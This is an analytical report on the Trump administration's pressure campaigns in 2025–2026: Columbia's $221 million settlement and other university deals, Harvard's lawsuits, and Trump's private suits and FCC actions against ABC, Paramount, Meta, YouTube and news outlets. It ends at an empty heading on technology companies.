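Columbia had more at risk than the widely reported $400 million. The government also stopped reimbursing active grants, held up renewals and made the university's scientists ineligible for new awards. It put most of Columbia's $1.3 billion in annual federal funding on hold, according to Columbia University's *Resolution of Federal Investigations and Restoration of the University's Research Funding* (2025), a letter from the acting president, Claire Shipman. The $221 million settlement equaled about two months of normal federal funding.

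Shipman argued that Columbia might win in court and still lose overall. According to Columbia University's *Resolution Agreement Frequently Asked Questions*, a judge might restore existing grants but not the university's eligibility for future ones. The claim about future grants is debatable, since a judge can forbid an agency to retaliate against an applicant. But agencies reject most grant applications anyway, so a university would struggle to prove that officials had turned one down out of hostility. Columbia also feared for its accreditation, its students' access to federal loans and the visas of thousands of foreign students and scholars, all of which officials could threaten separately.

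### Columbia's March concessions

On 13 March 2025 officials sent Columbia a list of demands it had to meet before they would discuss its funding. They wanted a ban on masks, a new disciplinary system, and at least five years of outside control over the department that teaches Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies.

Columbia agreed to most of this on 21 March. It restricted masks at protests and hired 36 security officers with powers of arrest. It avoided handing the department to an outsider, but assigned a senior vice provost to review its regional studies programmes, beginning with the Middle East. The trustees also moved student discipline from the University Senate, which includes professors and students, to the provost. Their later statement, reproduced in *Items related to the Columbia Deal (July 15-23, 2025)* (2025), confirms that the provost's office can now interpret and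 change the rules on protest as well as enforce them.

These concessions did not bring the money back. The interim president, Katrina Armstrong, resigned a week after announcing them, and in April the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, stopped paying Columbia's remaining grants. In June the Education Department told Columbia's accreditor that the university no longer appeared to meet accreditation standards. Columbia had accepted most of the opening demands but still had to negotiate, now from a weaker position.

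### The July agreement

Under the settlement of 23 July 2025, Columbia owes the government $200 million in three equal annual instalments, and it put $21 million into a fund for employees with claims of antisemitic discrimination or harassment. In its published answers to questions about the deal, Columbia said that the federal government determined the $200 million figure. Columbia admitted no wrongdoing and said that it had settled to prevent further harm.

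The agreement lasts three years. According to Columbia University's *Our Resolution With the Federal Government*, it codifies the March reforms, so the university can no longer quietly reverse them.

An independent monitor, whom both sides had to approve, checks Columbia's compliance. The first was Bart Schwartz of the consultancy Guidepost Solutions. In January 2026 the two sides replaced him with Charles Cooper, a conservative lawyer who served in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department. Columbia University's *Update on Columbia's Resolution Agreement with the Federal Government* (2026) attributes the change to "administrative and logistical reasons". The monitor may inspect records and recommend changes but cannot rule that Columbia has broken the law.

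If the government thinks Columbia has broken the agreement, it must give notice, allow time for a correction and go to arbitration before it sues. The law firms got no such procedure, but Columbia's covers only breaches of the agreement. Klein and Berney point out in *ZOA Review of Government Deal with Columbia University* that the government may still investigate, sue or defund Columbia over anything the university does after signing. They write for the Zionist Organization of America, which supports the deal, and count this as one of the deal's merits.

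Columbia promised not to give unlawful racial preferences in admissions and to hand over data on the applicants it accepts and rejects. The data must show race, grades and test scores, according to the Deccan Herald. Dorf on Law's *Will the Columbia and Brown Agreements Affect Student Body Diversity?* (2025) argues that the promise adds nothing to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions. That ruling let universities consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, and the agreement does not forbid this. Eight days after signing, Columbia published essay questions that still invited such answers.

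The data could matter more than the promise. Minority applicants tend to have more to write about race, so a university that reads these essays honestly may produce statistics that look like unlawful preference. Dorf on Law recognises this risk but doubts the deal adds much to it, because the Education Department could have obtained the data anyway.

Academic independence is the hardest part of the agreement to assess. One clause denies the government any authority to dictate hiring, admissions or the content of academic speech, a principle Shipman called "our north star". Yet Columbia must review the leadership and curriculum of its Middle East programmes to ensure they are "comprehensive and balanced". It must also appoint new professors jointly in Jewish studies and fields such as economics, ask foreign applicants why they want to study in the United States, and reduce its financial dependence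 on foreign students.

No official can choose a Columbia professor under these terms. But the provost has to review those departments knowing that Columbia's grants depend on the goodwill of the monitor and the Justice Department, who will check its compliance. Klein and Berney worry instead that the independence clause will let Columbia keep professors they want dismissed. ACTA, a group of university trustees and alumni, thinks the agreement contains valuable reforms and leaves academic freedom intact. It also points out that a monitor is less intrusive than the court supervision the government originally wanted.

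Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary and former president of Harvard, gave the best-known academic defence of Columbia's deal with the administration. He had praised Harvard for rejecting the administration's demands in April, but he called the Columbia agreement an excellent model for other universities, including Harvard. He argued that Columbia had kept its autonomy, recovered its research money and committed to reforms it needed anyway.

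Summers has a strong case about what Columbia gave up, at least on paper, because many of the terms repeat existing law or policies that Columbia had already adopted. His critics mostly object to how the government obtained those terms. Creeley had warned for months that officials were disregarding federal law at Columbia (*FIRE statement on Columbia University's settlement with Trump administration*, 2025). His organisation, FIRE, defends free speech on campus and has often criticised universities from the right as well as the left. Calling the settlement a model also encourages officials to freeze the next university's money before they have proved anything, which Summers does not seem to consider.

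### The other settlements

Six universities settled in 2025.

| University | Date | Payment | Main policy terms | Federal money affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn | 1 July | None | Revised a transgender swimmer's records and its policies on transgender athletes | $175 million frozen |
| Columbia | 23 July | $221 million | Monitor, admissions data, review of Middle East programmes, protest rules | $400 million cancelled; most of $1.3 billion a year on hold |
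| Brown | 30 July | $50 million over ten years | Federal definitions of male and female, admissions data, no use of race in admissions | $510 million threatened |
| Virginia | 22 October | None | Justice Department guidance on discrimination | No freeze; over $400 million in federal research funds in fiscal 2024 |
| Cornell | 7 November | $60 million over three years | Justice Department guidance used to train staff | More than $250 million |
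| Northwestern | Late November | $75 million over three years | Ended a 2024 agreement with protesters | $790 million frozen |

The four universities that agreed to pay promised $406 million in total, more than half of it from Columbia. In the later deals, some of the money goes to recipients other than the Treasury. Brown will pay its $50 million to local organisations that train workers, although the National Association of Scholars' *Columbia and Beyond* lists it as a fine. Half of Cornell's payment goes to agricultural research. A university president can defend this spending to professors and donors more easily than a payment to the Treasury.

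The payments were not a consistent share of the frozen funds. Northwestern promised to pay the equivalent of just under a tenth of its frozen funds and Cornell nearly a quarter, while Penn paid nothing. The Penn case was about women's sport, so there were fewer allegations to settle. Brown seems to have bargained well, since it accepted the same admissions clause as Columbia but avoided a monitor.

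The University of Virginia kept its funding but lost its president. The Justice Department had opened seven investigations in nine weeks, many about the university's response to Trump's order to end diversity programmes. Jim Ryan resigned in June 2025, saying that the government had threatened to gut the university's funding if he stayed. Four months later, his interim successor signed a deal that required no payment and no monitor.

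In October 2026 the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill became the seventh university to settle. It promised not to use or analyse racial data in admissions and to award scholarships without regard to race, according to *UNC Settles With Trump Admin to Resolve Civil Rights Investigations* (Knott, 2026). Columbia, by contrast, must compile admissions figures by race and hand them over. Under a general rule, both universities would have known which approach the government considers lawful.

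### Whether the money came back

Columbia recovered most of its withheld research money. A week after the deal, the university reported that agencies had restored more than half of the cancelled grants and that payments had begun to arrive. A later Duke Law summary describes roughly $400 million in withheld grants as reinstated. About 80 per cent of Columbia's research grants come from HHS, which had signed the agreement, so the university did not have to persuade many other agencies.

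But Columbia did not recover every grant. The settlement removed the penalty aimed at Columbia, but it did not reverse nationwide cuts to research on subjects the government disliked, such as climate change and some areas of public health. Much of the evidence comes from the universities, which have an interest in showing that their concessions worked.

The government soon made new demands of the universities that had settled. Penn's agreement covered only its sports policies and bound only the Education Department. In November 2025 the EEOC, the employment discrimination agency, sued Penn for the names and contact details of Jewish employees and members of Jewish groups, as part of an antisemitism investigation. Penn refused to hand over the lists, and many of the Jewish staff the agency said it was protecting also objected to the request.

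### The compact

The White House had made a more sweeping demand on 1 October 2025, when it sent nine universities a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". Two of them, Brown and Penn, had settled in July. The others were Arizona, Dartmouth, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Southern California, Texas, Vanderbilt and Virginia.

A university that signed the compact would get preferential access to federal money. In return, it would freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15 per cent of its undergraduates, require standardised admissions tests and ignore race and sex in admissions. It would also change or abolish departments that belittled or deliberately punished conservative ideas. Universities could choose other values if they were willing to "forego federal benefits". That wording made the compact look like an unconstitutional condition, because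 it tied public money to a university's opinions.

MIT was the first to refuse the compact, on 10 October. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that "scientific funding should be based on scientific merit alone". Two days later Trump offered the compact to every American university. Brown, Penn, Southern California, Virginia and Dartmouth had refused by 18 October, and Arizona declined to sign on 20 October. Vanderbilt offered comments without accepting, and Texas gave no public answer. A few small institutions, such as New College of Florida, volunteered to join.

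The compact would have required more of universities than most of the settlements did, but they found it much easier to refuse. Nobody had yet lost a grant over it, and MIT had shown that a university could say no without an immediate penalty. The clearest example is Virginia, which turned down the compact on 17 October and signed its own settlement five days later, while the Justice Department's investigations were still open. Brown and Penn also learned that their settlements did not oblige them to accept the compact.

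### Harvard's lawsuit

The administration sent Harvard its main demands on 11 April 2025. It wanted an outside audit of the range of political views in every department, and new hiring wherever that range fell short. It also wanted Harvard to end its diversity programmes, reduce the power of some professors and students, screen foreign applicants for hostility to American values and report foreign students who broke university rules. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused on 14 April, and within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants. Harvard sued on 21 April, and the administration made further cuts in May.

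Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard on 3 September 2025, holding that the government had retaliated against the university for protected speech and had ignored the steps that Title VI requires. She agreed that Harvard should have done more, and sooner, about antisemitism on campus. But she found little connection between that problem and the research the government had stopped funding, and called the antisemitism accusation a "smokescreen" for an ideological attack.

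Agencies started paying Harvard again that month, so the university had regained research money through a lawsuit, without a settlement. The administration then put pressure on Harvard in other ways. In September the Education Department put it under tighter financial supervision, and HHS began a process that could bar it from all federal grants and contracts. The government had already tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but Burroughs had blocked that too.

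In March 2026 the Justice Department sued Harvard over antisemitism, seeking to recover more than $1 billion in past grants and to end all federal funding. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in August. According to Harvard Magazine's *Antisemitism Case Against Harvard Dismissed* (2026), he found that the government had described no continuing violation. Most of the incidents in its complaint dated from the 2023–24 academic year, and it had not formally notified Harvard of a violation until 30 June 2025. The Justice Department objected that it could never win such a case if a university could escape liability by changing its policies. Stearns replied that Congress wrote the law to make universities comply, not to punish them. Since Harvard had changed its policies, he thought the government had in a sense already won.

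Judge Stearns's reasoning implies that Columbia might have had a good defence and not needed to pay, because it had announced its reforms two months before HHS notified it of a violation. Another judge could disagree, and the government has appealed. The ruling also shows that Harvard was less defiant than its reputation suggests. It had adopted a widely used definition of antisemitism, rewritten its protest rules and tightened discipline, much as Columbia had, but it kept the power to decide those changes for itself.

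The government appealed Burroughs's ruling too, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government largely dropped its arguments about antisemitism. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract dispute, so Harvard should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

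The choice of court matters because the claims court can award compensation but normally cannot order an agency to stop retaliating. A university would have to pay for its research while it sued over individual grants, perhaps for years, and officials could keep freezing its money. Velchik had some support from an August 2025 Supreme Court decision about NIH grants. In the controlling opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett sent challenges to grant terminations to the claims court but let district courts hear challenges to the policies behind them.

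Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, who had also represented WilmerHale against Trump's executive order, answered that Harvard wanted protection from future retaliation, which only a district court could give. All three judges seemed sceptical of the government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Judge Sandra Lynch told Velchik that "there was no investigation" and that the administration appeared to be avoiding the law and the facts. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

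Harvard's other disputes have also gone well for it so far. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge dismissed the government's suit accusing Harvard of withholding admissions data, because the government had again skipped legally required steps, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now*. The government may be able to sue again. The day after the funding argument, the First Circuit considered Trump's ban on Harvard's foreign students, which had expired more than ten months earlier. Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban* reports that the judges questioned whether there was anything left to decide.

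Harvard was also negotiating throughout. In the summer of 2025 the press reported talks about a payment of $500 million, and in February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion. The demand rose after Harvard won in court, which is odd if it reflected the strength of the government's legal case. Higher Ed Dive observed that news reports had placed Harvard close to a deal for months, but Harvard was still fighting the government in court in November 2026.

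### The University of California

Professors and researchers at the University of California went to court, while the university negotiated instead of suing. In the summer of 2025 the administration suspended $584 million of UCLA's research funding over alleged antisemitism and racial discrimination. It then asked for $1 billion, plus $172 million for people with discrimination claims. A coalition of faculty associations and unions sued, and on 14 November 2025 Judge Rita Lin barred the administration from using funding cuts to force the university into a settlement.

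Researchers had already brought a separate class action in June 2025, after agencies cancelled their grants for supposedly promoting diversity or "environmental justice". Lower courts ordered the government to restore the money. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (Quinn 2026, *Supreme Court Leaves UC Researchers' Grant Restoration Victory in Place*). The justices gave no reason, so the order sets no precedent for Harvard or anyone else. But it left in place a ruling that, according to *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* (Spitalniak 2026), stops officials from withdrawing money because they oppose a project's topic.

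In September 2026 the researchers asked the court to approve a separate settlement with one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 24 grants. Lieff Cabraser's *EPA and UC Researchers Reach Proposed Settlement of EPA-Related Claims* (2026), a statement from the researchers' lawyers, says that the agency would end or indefinitely suspend these grants only for specified violations and after proper notice. It would also extend eligible grants, at no extra cost to the government, to help make up for the time the researchers had lost.

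## Media and platform companies: Trump's private lawsuits and federal approvals

Trump sued media and technology companies as a private citizen, while officials he had appointed decided what happened to their mergers, broadcast licences and antitrust cases. Between December 2024 and September 2025, ABC, Meta, X, Paramount and YouTube agreed to pay a total of about $91.5 million to settle his claims. The disclosed money went towards Trump's presidential library, a White House ballroom, legal fees and the people who had sued alongside him, and none of it went to the Treasury. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the BBC refused to settle and are still in court.

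### One man as plaintiff and president

A company facing an ordinary lawsuit compares the price of a settlement with the cost and risk of a trial. If the plaintiff is the president, the company must also consider what his appointees could do to the rest of its business. For broadcasters, the most important agency is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It licenses television stations, including several that ABC and CBS own in the largest cities, and no company can buy a station unless the FCC finds that the sale serves "the public interest". Presidents used to treat the FCC as independent, but in February 2025 Trump ordered such agencies to submit to White House supervision. That December, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators that his agency was not formally independent.

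A company that Trump sues can feel pressure over a merger that needs federal approval even if his lawsuit never mentions it, which makes the pressure hard to challenge in court. A law firm could ask a judge to strike down the executive order against it, but the judge in a defamation case decides only whether the defendant defamed the plaintiff. A First Amendment retaliation claim requires a government penalty, and a private lawsuit is not one.

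A settlement also gives the company very little it can enforce. Columbia's agreement bound the departments that had stopped its grants, but a settlement with Trump as a private person ends only his private claim. A company that settles to protect a merger cannot have FCC approval written into the agreement, because paying for an official decision would be bribery.

Trump describes the lawsuits as a way to make a dishonest press answer for its errors. Some of the errors were real.

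### ABC and the Stephanopoulos interview

On 10 March 2024 the ABC anchor George Stephanopoulos said several times on air that a jury had found Trump liable for rape. The jury, in a civil case brought by the writer E. Jean Carroll, had found him liable for sexual abuse and defamation, but not for rape as New York's criminal law then defined it. Trump sued ABC in Florida for defamation.

ABC had a respectable defence. The judge in Carroll's case had written that the jury's finding amounted to rape in the everyday sense, so ABC could argue that the broadcast was substantially true. Trump also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that ABC knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set that standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to other public figures. Many press lawyers thought ABC could have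 won on actual malice. But the Florida judge had refused to dismiss the case in July 2024, and a trial would have exposed ABC's internal messages about the interview.

ABC settled Trump's lawsuit on 14 December 2024, a day after the judge ordered Trump and Stephanopoulos to testify under oath. It agreed to give $15 million towards Trump's presidential library and $1 million for his legal fees, and to publish a note of regret, according to Michigan Public's *ABC agrees to give $15 million to Trump's presidential library* (2024). Private foundations raise the money for such libraries, and federal law does not limit how much a donor may give those foundations.

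Trump had won the election by then but had not taken office, so no federal official had yet penalised ABC. The company still had reason to worry about the FCC. Trump had called for ABC to lose its licence after it hosted his debate with Kamala Harris in September 2024, and a conservative group had complained to the FCC about how the moderators handled it. The FCC's outgoing Democratic chair dismissed the complaint in January 2025, but Carr revived it on 22 January, less than six weeks after ABC settled.

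### Meta, X and YouTube

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued all three that July, claiming they had censored him. Because the First Amendment does not bind private companies, he argued the platforms had acted on the government's behalf, under pressure from Democratic politicians.

Most lawyers thought these claims were very weak. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022 because the complaint did not show that the government was responsible for the company's decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to publish in its main feeds are protected expression. Officials can break the law by coercing a company into silencing someone, as *NRA v. Vullo* confirmed, but the natural defendants in such a case are the officials.

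When Trump returned to power, the companies had spent more than three years either winning his lawsuits or waiting on them. Meta settled in January 2025 for $25 million, and X, formerly Twitter, settled the following month for about $10 million (both figures from Value the Markets' *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension*). YouTube, which Google owns, settled in September for $24.5 million. PBS's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump’s account suspension* (2025) reports that $22 million of this was earmarked for the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit helping to finance Trump's White House ballroom. The remaining $2.5 million went to other plaintiffs, including the American Conservative Union and the writer Naomi Wolf, according to Good Morning America. YouTube admitted no liability.

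| Company | Settled | Payment | Recipients | Business before the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC (owned by Disney) | 14 December 2024 | $16 million | $15 million to the library; $1 million for legal fees | Station licences; an FCC complaint about the 2024 debate |
| Meta | 29 January 2025 | $25 million | $22 million to the library; the rest to legal fees and other plaintiffs | An antitrust trial due in April |
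| X | February 2025 | About $10 million | Terms not published | A securities lawsuit against its owner, Elon Musk |
| Paramount (owner of CBS) | 1 July 2025 | $16 million | The library, after legal fees | An $8 billion merger with Skydance |
| YouTube (owned by Google) | 29 September 2025 | $24.5 million | $22 million for the ballroom; $2.5 million to other plaintiffs | Two antitrust cases |

The best evidence that Meta was buying favour is a Wall Street Journal report about a November 2024 dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. Trump reportedly told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that they would have to resolve the lawsuit before Zuckerberg could be "brought into the tent". If that account is accurate, the lawsuit was an obstacle to good relations with the new administration, whatever its chances in court.

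X fits this pattern less well. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, and he was running the administration's cost-cutting effort when X settled. The lawsuit is unlikely to have frightened him. The payment looks more like a favour between allies, although X's lawyers may have just wanted to end an old case.

### Paramount and "60 Minutes"

The Paramount case had the clearest connection to a pending federal decision. In July 2024 Paramount agreed to merge with Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison. Because Paramount owned CBS, the merger needed FCC approval to transfer the licences of CBS's television stations.

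In October 2024, CBS interviewed Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, for its news programme "60 Minutes". The network aired one part of her answer to a question about Israel's prime minister in a preview and a different part in the main broadcast. Trump accused CBS of editing the interview to make her sound better. He sued under a Texas law that protects consumers from deceptive business practices. A defamation claim would have been difficult because the interview was not about him. He asked for $10 billion, which he later raised to $20 billion.

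Press freedom lawyers widely dismissed the claim as baseless. Viewers had not bought anything from CBS, and shortening an interview is ordinary editing. Paramount told the court that the suit had no basis in law or fact. A ruling in Trump's later case against the BBC does not bind Texas courts, but it suggests that Paramount would have had a good chance of winning. Trump accused the BBC of breaking a similar Florida law, and in November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, a Trump appointee, threw out that claim because a documentary is not commercial speech, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026).

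The lawsuit and the merger review overlapped. In November 2024 Carr, whom Trump had just chosen to lead the FCC, said that a complaint about the Harris interview would probably come up when the agency reviewed the merger. The FCC's outgoing chair dismissed the complaint in January, but Carr revived it along with the one against ABC. At his request, CBS handed over the full transcript and footage, which showed that both clips came from the same answer. Bill Owens, the executive producer of "60 Minutes", resigned in April, saying he could no longer run the programme independently. The head of CBS News left in May.

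Paramount settled on 1 July 2025, agreeing to pay $16 million to cover legal fees and a contribution to Trump's future presidential library. It did not apologise, but it promised that "60 Minutes" would publish transcripts of future interviews with presidential candidates after they aired. Trump then said he expected another $20 million in advertising and public service announcements from the new owners. Paramount had already said that its settlement included no such announcements. As with the law firms, the president claimed more than the published terms contained.

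On 22 July Skydance wrote to the FCC, promising that the merged company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, would offer programming with a range of political viewpoints, and would employ an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias. The FCC approved the merger two days later by two votes to one and made the promises conditions of its approval. Carr said that Trump's lawsuit had played no part in the review. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, voted against the merger and condemned the conditions as government control over news.

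Federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, so a general rule requiring CBS to balance its politics or appoint a bias monitor would have been open to an obvious legal challenge. The FCC avoided that problem by approving terms offered by Skydance, which wanted a merger. There is a good argument that this was an unconstitutional condition, because Skydance gave up some editorial freedom in return for a licence transfer. But the companies most entitled to make that argument in court had volunteered the terms.

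The merger closed on 7 August 2025, about five weeks after the settlement. Nobody can show that the FCC would have refused to approve it if Paramount had kept fighting the lawsuit. The new owners chose Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman, and made Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist who had often accused the mainstream press of left-wing bias, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December, Weiss postponed a "60 Minutes" report about Venezuelans whom the administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent called the decision political. Weiss said the report needed more work, and CBS broadcast it a month later.

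CBS also announced the end of Stephen Colbert's late-night show on 17 July, a week before the approval and three days after Colbert had called the settlement a "big fat bribe" on air. The company said its reasons were purely financial, which may be true, as the show was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars a year. Many people still doubted the explanation because of the timing.

None of this satisfied Trump for long. In December 2025, after "60 Minutes" interviewed one of his Republican critics, he complained that the programme had become worse under its new owners.

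### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licences

ABC settled seven months before Paramount, so its experience since then is a better test of whether settling protects a company from further government action. The FCC had already revived the complaint about the presidential debate when, in March 2025, Carr opened an investigation into whether the diversity programmes at ABC and Disney broke equal employment rules.

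That September, after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the ABC late-night comedy host Jimmy Kimmel said in a monologue that Trump's supporters were trying to portray the suspect as anyone other than one of them. On a podcast on 17 September, Carr called for ABC to act, saying, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC's programmes, announced within hours that they would stop showing Kimmel. ABC then suspended his show indefinitely.

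Nexstar needed Carr's agency to approve its $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another station owner. This put ABC under pressure from the regulator and from a business partner that depended on the regulator. Nexstar said it had made its own decision, and Carr denied having threatened anyone. Some Republicans disagreed, including Senator Ted Cruz, who disliked what Kimmel had said but compared Carr's remark to a gangster's threat.

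Many customers also cancelled their subscriptions to Disney's streaming services, and hundreds of actors and writers signed a protest letter. Kimmel returned on 23 September, after less than a week, but Nexstar and Sinclair kept him off their stations for three more days. Trump responded by suggesting that he might go after ABC again, and he publicly cited the earlier settlement as a reason: "Last time I went after them, they gave me $16 Million Dollars."

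The most serious threat came in April 2026, after Kimmel made a joke that infuriated Trump. Trump and his wife publicly called for ABC to fire Kimmel, and the next day the FCC ordered all eight of ABC's own stations to apply early for licence renewal. The applications were not due for another two to five years, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) notes that the FCC had not used this power in more than half a century. It had never before reviewed all of a network's own stations at once.

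A station can keep broadcasting while the FCC considers its application to renew its licence. But the FCC can demand documents, hold hearings and eventually refuse to renew the licence, which the station needs to operate. The process can worry a broadcaster for years even if the FCC never reaches a decision.

The FCC said it was pursuing its inquiry into Disney's diversity programmes. Carr blamed the early review on Disney's evasive answers to requests for documents and denied any political motive, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). An agency is entitled to investigate employment discrimination and to insist on proper answers. But Carr also wanted to examine whether the stations served the public interest, which gave him a way to consider what they broadcast. He was also pressing ABC to make "The View", its morning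 talk show, follow equal-time rules. These require a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer it to the candidate's opponents, but they exempt news interviews.

ABC filed the applications under protest in May. By the end of July it had told the FCC that the review was a warning to every media company to "accommodate the Administration's view" of the news or "pay the price", according to MediaPost's *ABC Blasts 'Extraordinary And Unprecedented' FCC License Probe* (2026). ABC and Disney sued in August.

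Judge Loren AliKhan, who had earlier struck down the order against the law firm Susman Godfrey, halted the FCC's early review of ABC's licences on 25 November 2026. She found that ABC was likely to prove First Amendment retaliation and wrote, "This is not a close case." She reasoned that the possible loss of its licences was enough to deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness from speaking freely. She refused a broader request to forbid any other form of coercion, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC called her decision wrong on the facts and the law. Her order is preliminary, and the stations' ordinary renewals start coming up in 2028 anyway.

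The settlement ended the lawsuit over Stephanopoulos, which is all it promised to do. ABC's later troubles were mostly about new broadcasts. This is a serious weakness in such deals, because a news company will offend the president again unless it changes what it broadcasts. ABC got more protection from about three months in court than from the $16 million settlement. Gomez drew the same lesson, urging broadcasters to choose "courage over capitulation", according to Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*.

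### The defendants who fought

Of the three news organisations still fighting Trump's private lawsuits, the Wall Street Journal has done best. In July 2025 it reported that a 2003 birthday album for Jeffrey Epstein, the financier later charged with sex trafficking, contained a suggestive letter bearing Trump's name. Trump denied writing the letter and sued the newspaper and its owner, Rupert Murdoch, for $10 billion. Epstein's estate later gave Congress a copy of the album that included such a letter. Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed the suit in April 2026 but let Trump amend it. On 31 October he dismissed it permanently, writing that Trump was "grasping at straws". ABC News' *'Grasping at straws'* (2026) reports that the judge gave weight to the Journal's decision to print Trump's denial. Trump is appealing.

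In September 2025, Trump sued The New York Times and Penguin Random House for a larger sum, $15 billion, over articles and a book about his finances. On 19 November 2026, Judge Steven Merryday removed 27 of the 34 challenged statements from the case but let it continue over the other seven, which accuse Trump of tax fraud, money laundering or similar crimes, according to Claims Journal's *NYT Must Face Trump $15 Billion Defamation Suit, Judge Rules* (2026). Merryday held that the journalists knew they needed an "explicit opinion from a qualified source" before making such accusations and had not obtained one.

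An appeals court may reject that reasoning. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can. Merryday put the journalists in the second category. If higher courts agree, reporters who accuse a politician of a complicated financial crime may need an expert to say so first. For now, the Times has to prepare for a possible trial.

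The BBC has the weakest case on the facts. Shortly before the 2024 election, it broadcast a documentary that joined two parts of Trump's 6 January 2021 speech, delivered almost an hour apart, which made him appear to call directly for violence. The BBC apologised, and its director-general and head of news resigned, but it refused to pay him. Trump sued for $10 billion in December 2025. On 10 November 2026, Judge Kuntz let the defamation claim proceed without deciding whether it was justified. Another judge had ordered Trump to testify under oath by 11 December, after the BBC's lawyers complained that he was delaying, according to Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). ABC had settled before Trump had to testify.

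In February 2025 the White House began excluding Associated Press (AP) journalists from the Oval Office and other small events because the agency would not adopt "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico. That April a Trump-appointed judge ordered the White House to restore access (Associated Press, *AP wins reinstatement to White House events*, 2025). In June an appeals panel let the White House keep the AP out of the smaller spaces while the administration appealed. The AP was still in litigation with the administration in November 2026.

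Trump extended this tactic in mid-September 2026, when he banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House. The outlets sued, and a judge rejected the administration's national security argument and ordered officials to restore access within about a week (Boggs and Thomas, 2026, *Judge orders Trump White House to restore CNN, MS Now, Politico access*). In October the outlets won another ruling that kept the ban from taking effect (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge blocks Trump administration from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico*).

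### Were these ordinary settlements?

Companies routinely settle weak lawsuits. The day after Paramount settled, George Cheeks, then one of its chief executives, told shareholders that companies often settle to avoid high legal costs, an adverse judgment and disruption to their business. Paramount had revenue of about $29 billion in 2024, so the $16 million settlement was a trivial expense, and no board would want its executives to spend years giving testimony to avoid it.

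The defence is most convincing for ABC. Its anchor had made a mistake, a judge had let the case go forward, and a Florida jury might have awarded far more than $16 million. The recent rulings against the New York Times and the BBC also support the companies' argument by showing that Trump can get past the first stage of a defamation case.

The settlement amounts did not match the legal risk. Meta and YouTube each paid more than ABC, although Trump's cases against them were much weaker. Paramount paid the same total as ABC over a claim that Paramount's own lawyers had called baseless. Trump's earlier lawsuits had also given the companies little reason for alarm. A court threw out his $475 million suit against CNN in 2023. Another court dismissed his case against the New York Times that year and later ordered him to pay nearly $400,000 of the defendants' legal costs.

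Legal costs also do not easily explain the timing. The three platforms had defended themselves since 2021 and settled only after Trump won the election, when they had already paid for much of the legal work.

The defendants that refused to settle face claims of between $10 billion and $15 billion each, so fear of losing would have given them good reason to pay too. But they mostly had no major request before the administration. The New York Times, the Journal's parent company and the BBC hold no American broadcast licences, and none was waiting for officials to approve a merger like Paramount's. The comparison with the companies that settled is imperfect, because journalism is also these organisations' main business. A newspaper that pays a politician to drop a weak claim damages its own product, whereas news provides only a small part of Disney's income and almost none of Google's.

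Litigation costs probably explain part of ABC's decision to settle and little of Paramount's, Meta's or YouTube's. That does not make the payments bribes. To prove bribery, a prosecutor would have to show that a company paid corruptly to influence an official decision, and settling a real lawsuit gives both sides an innocent explanation. Paramount's executives had reportedly worried before they settled that the payment could be treated as a bribe. They paid $16 million, the same as ABC, which allowed them to defend the amount as the going rate.

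## Large technology companies: donations, concessions and government shares

Large technology companies gave Trump money and changed policies he disliked without waiting for an executive order. Meta, X and YouTube settled his private lawsuits, but they and others also made concessions that no lawsuit required. The companies wanted tariff exemptions, licences to sell chips abroad and help against foreign regulators. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple were also fighting federal antitrust cases. The companies did fairly well on trade, but the antitrust cases continued, and so far they have avoided being broken up mostly because of judges' decisions.

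### The inauguration and the ballroom

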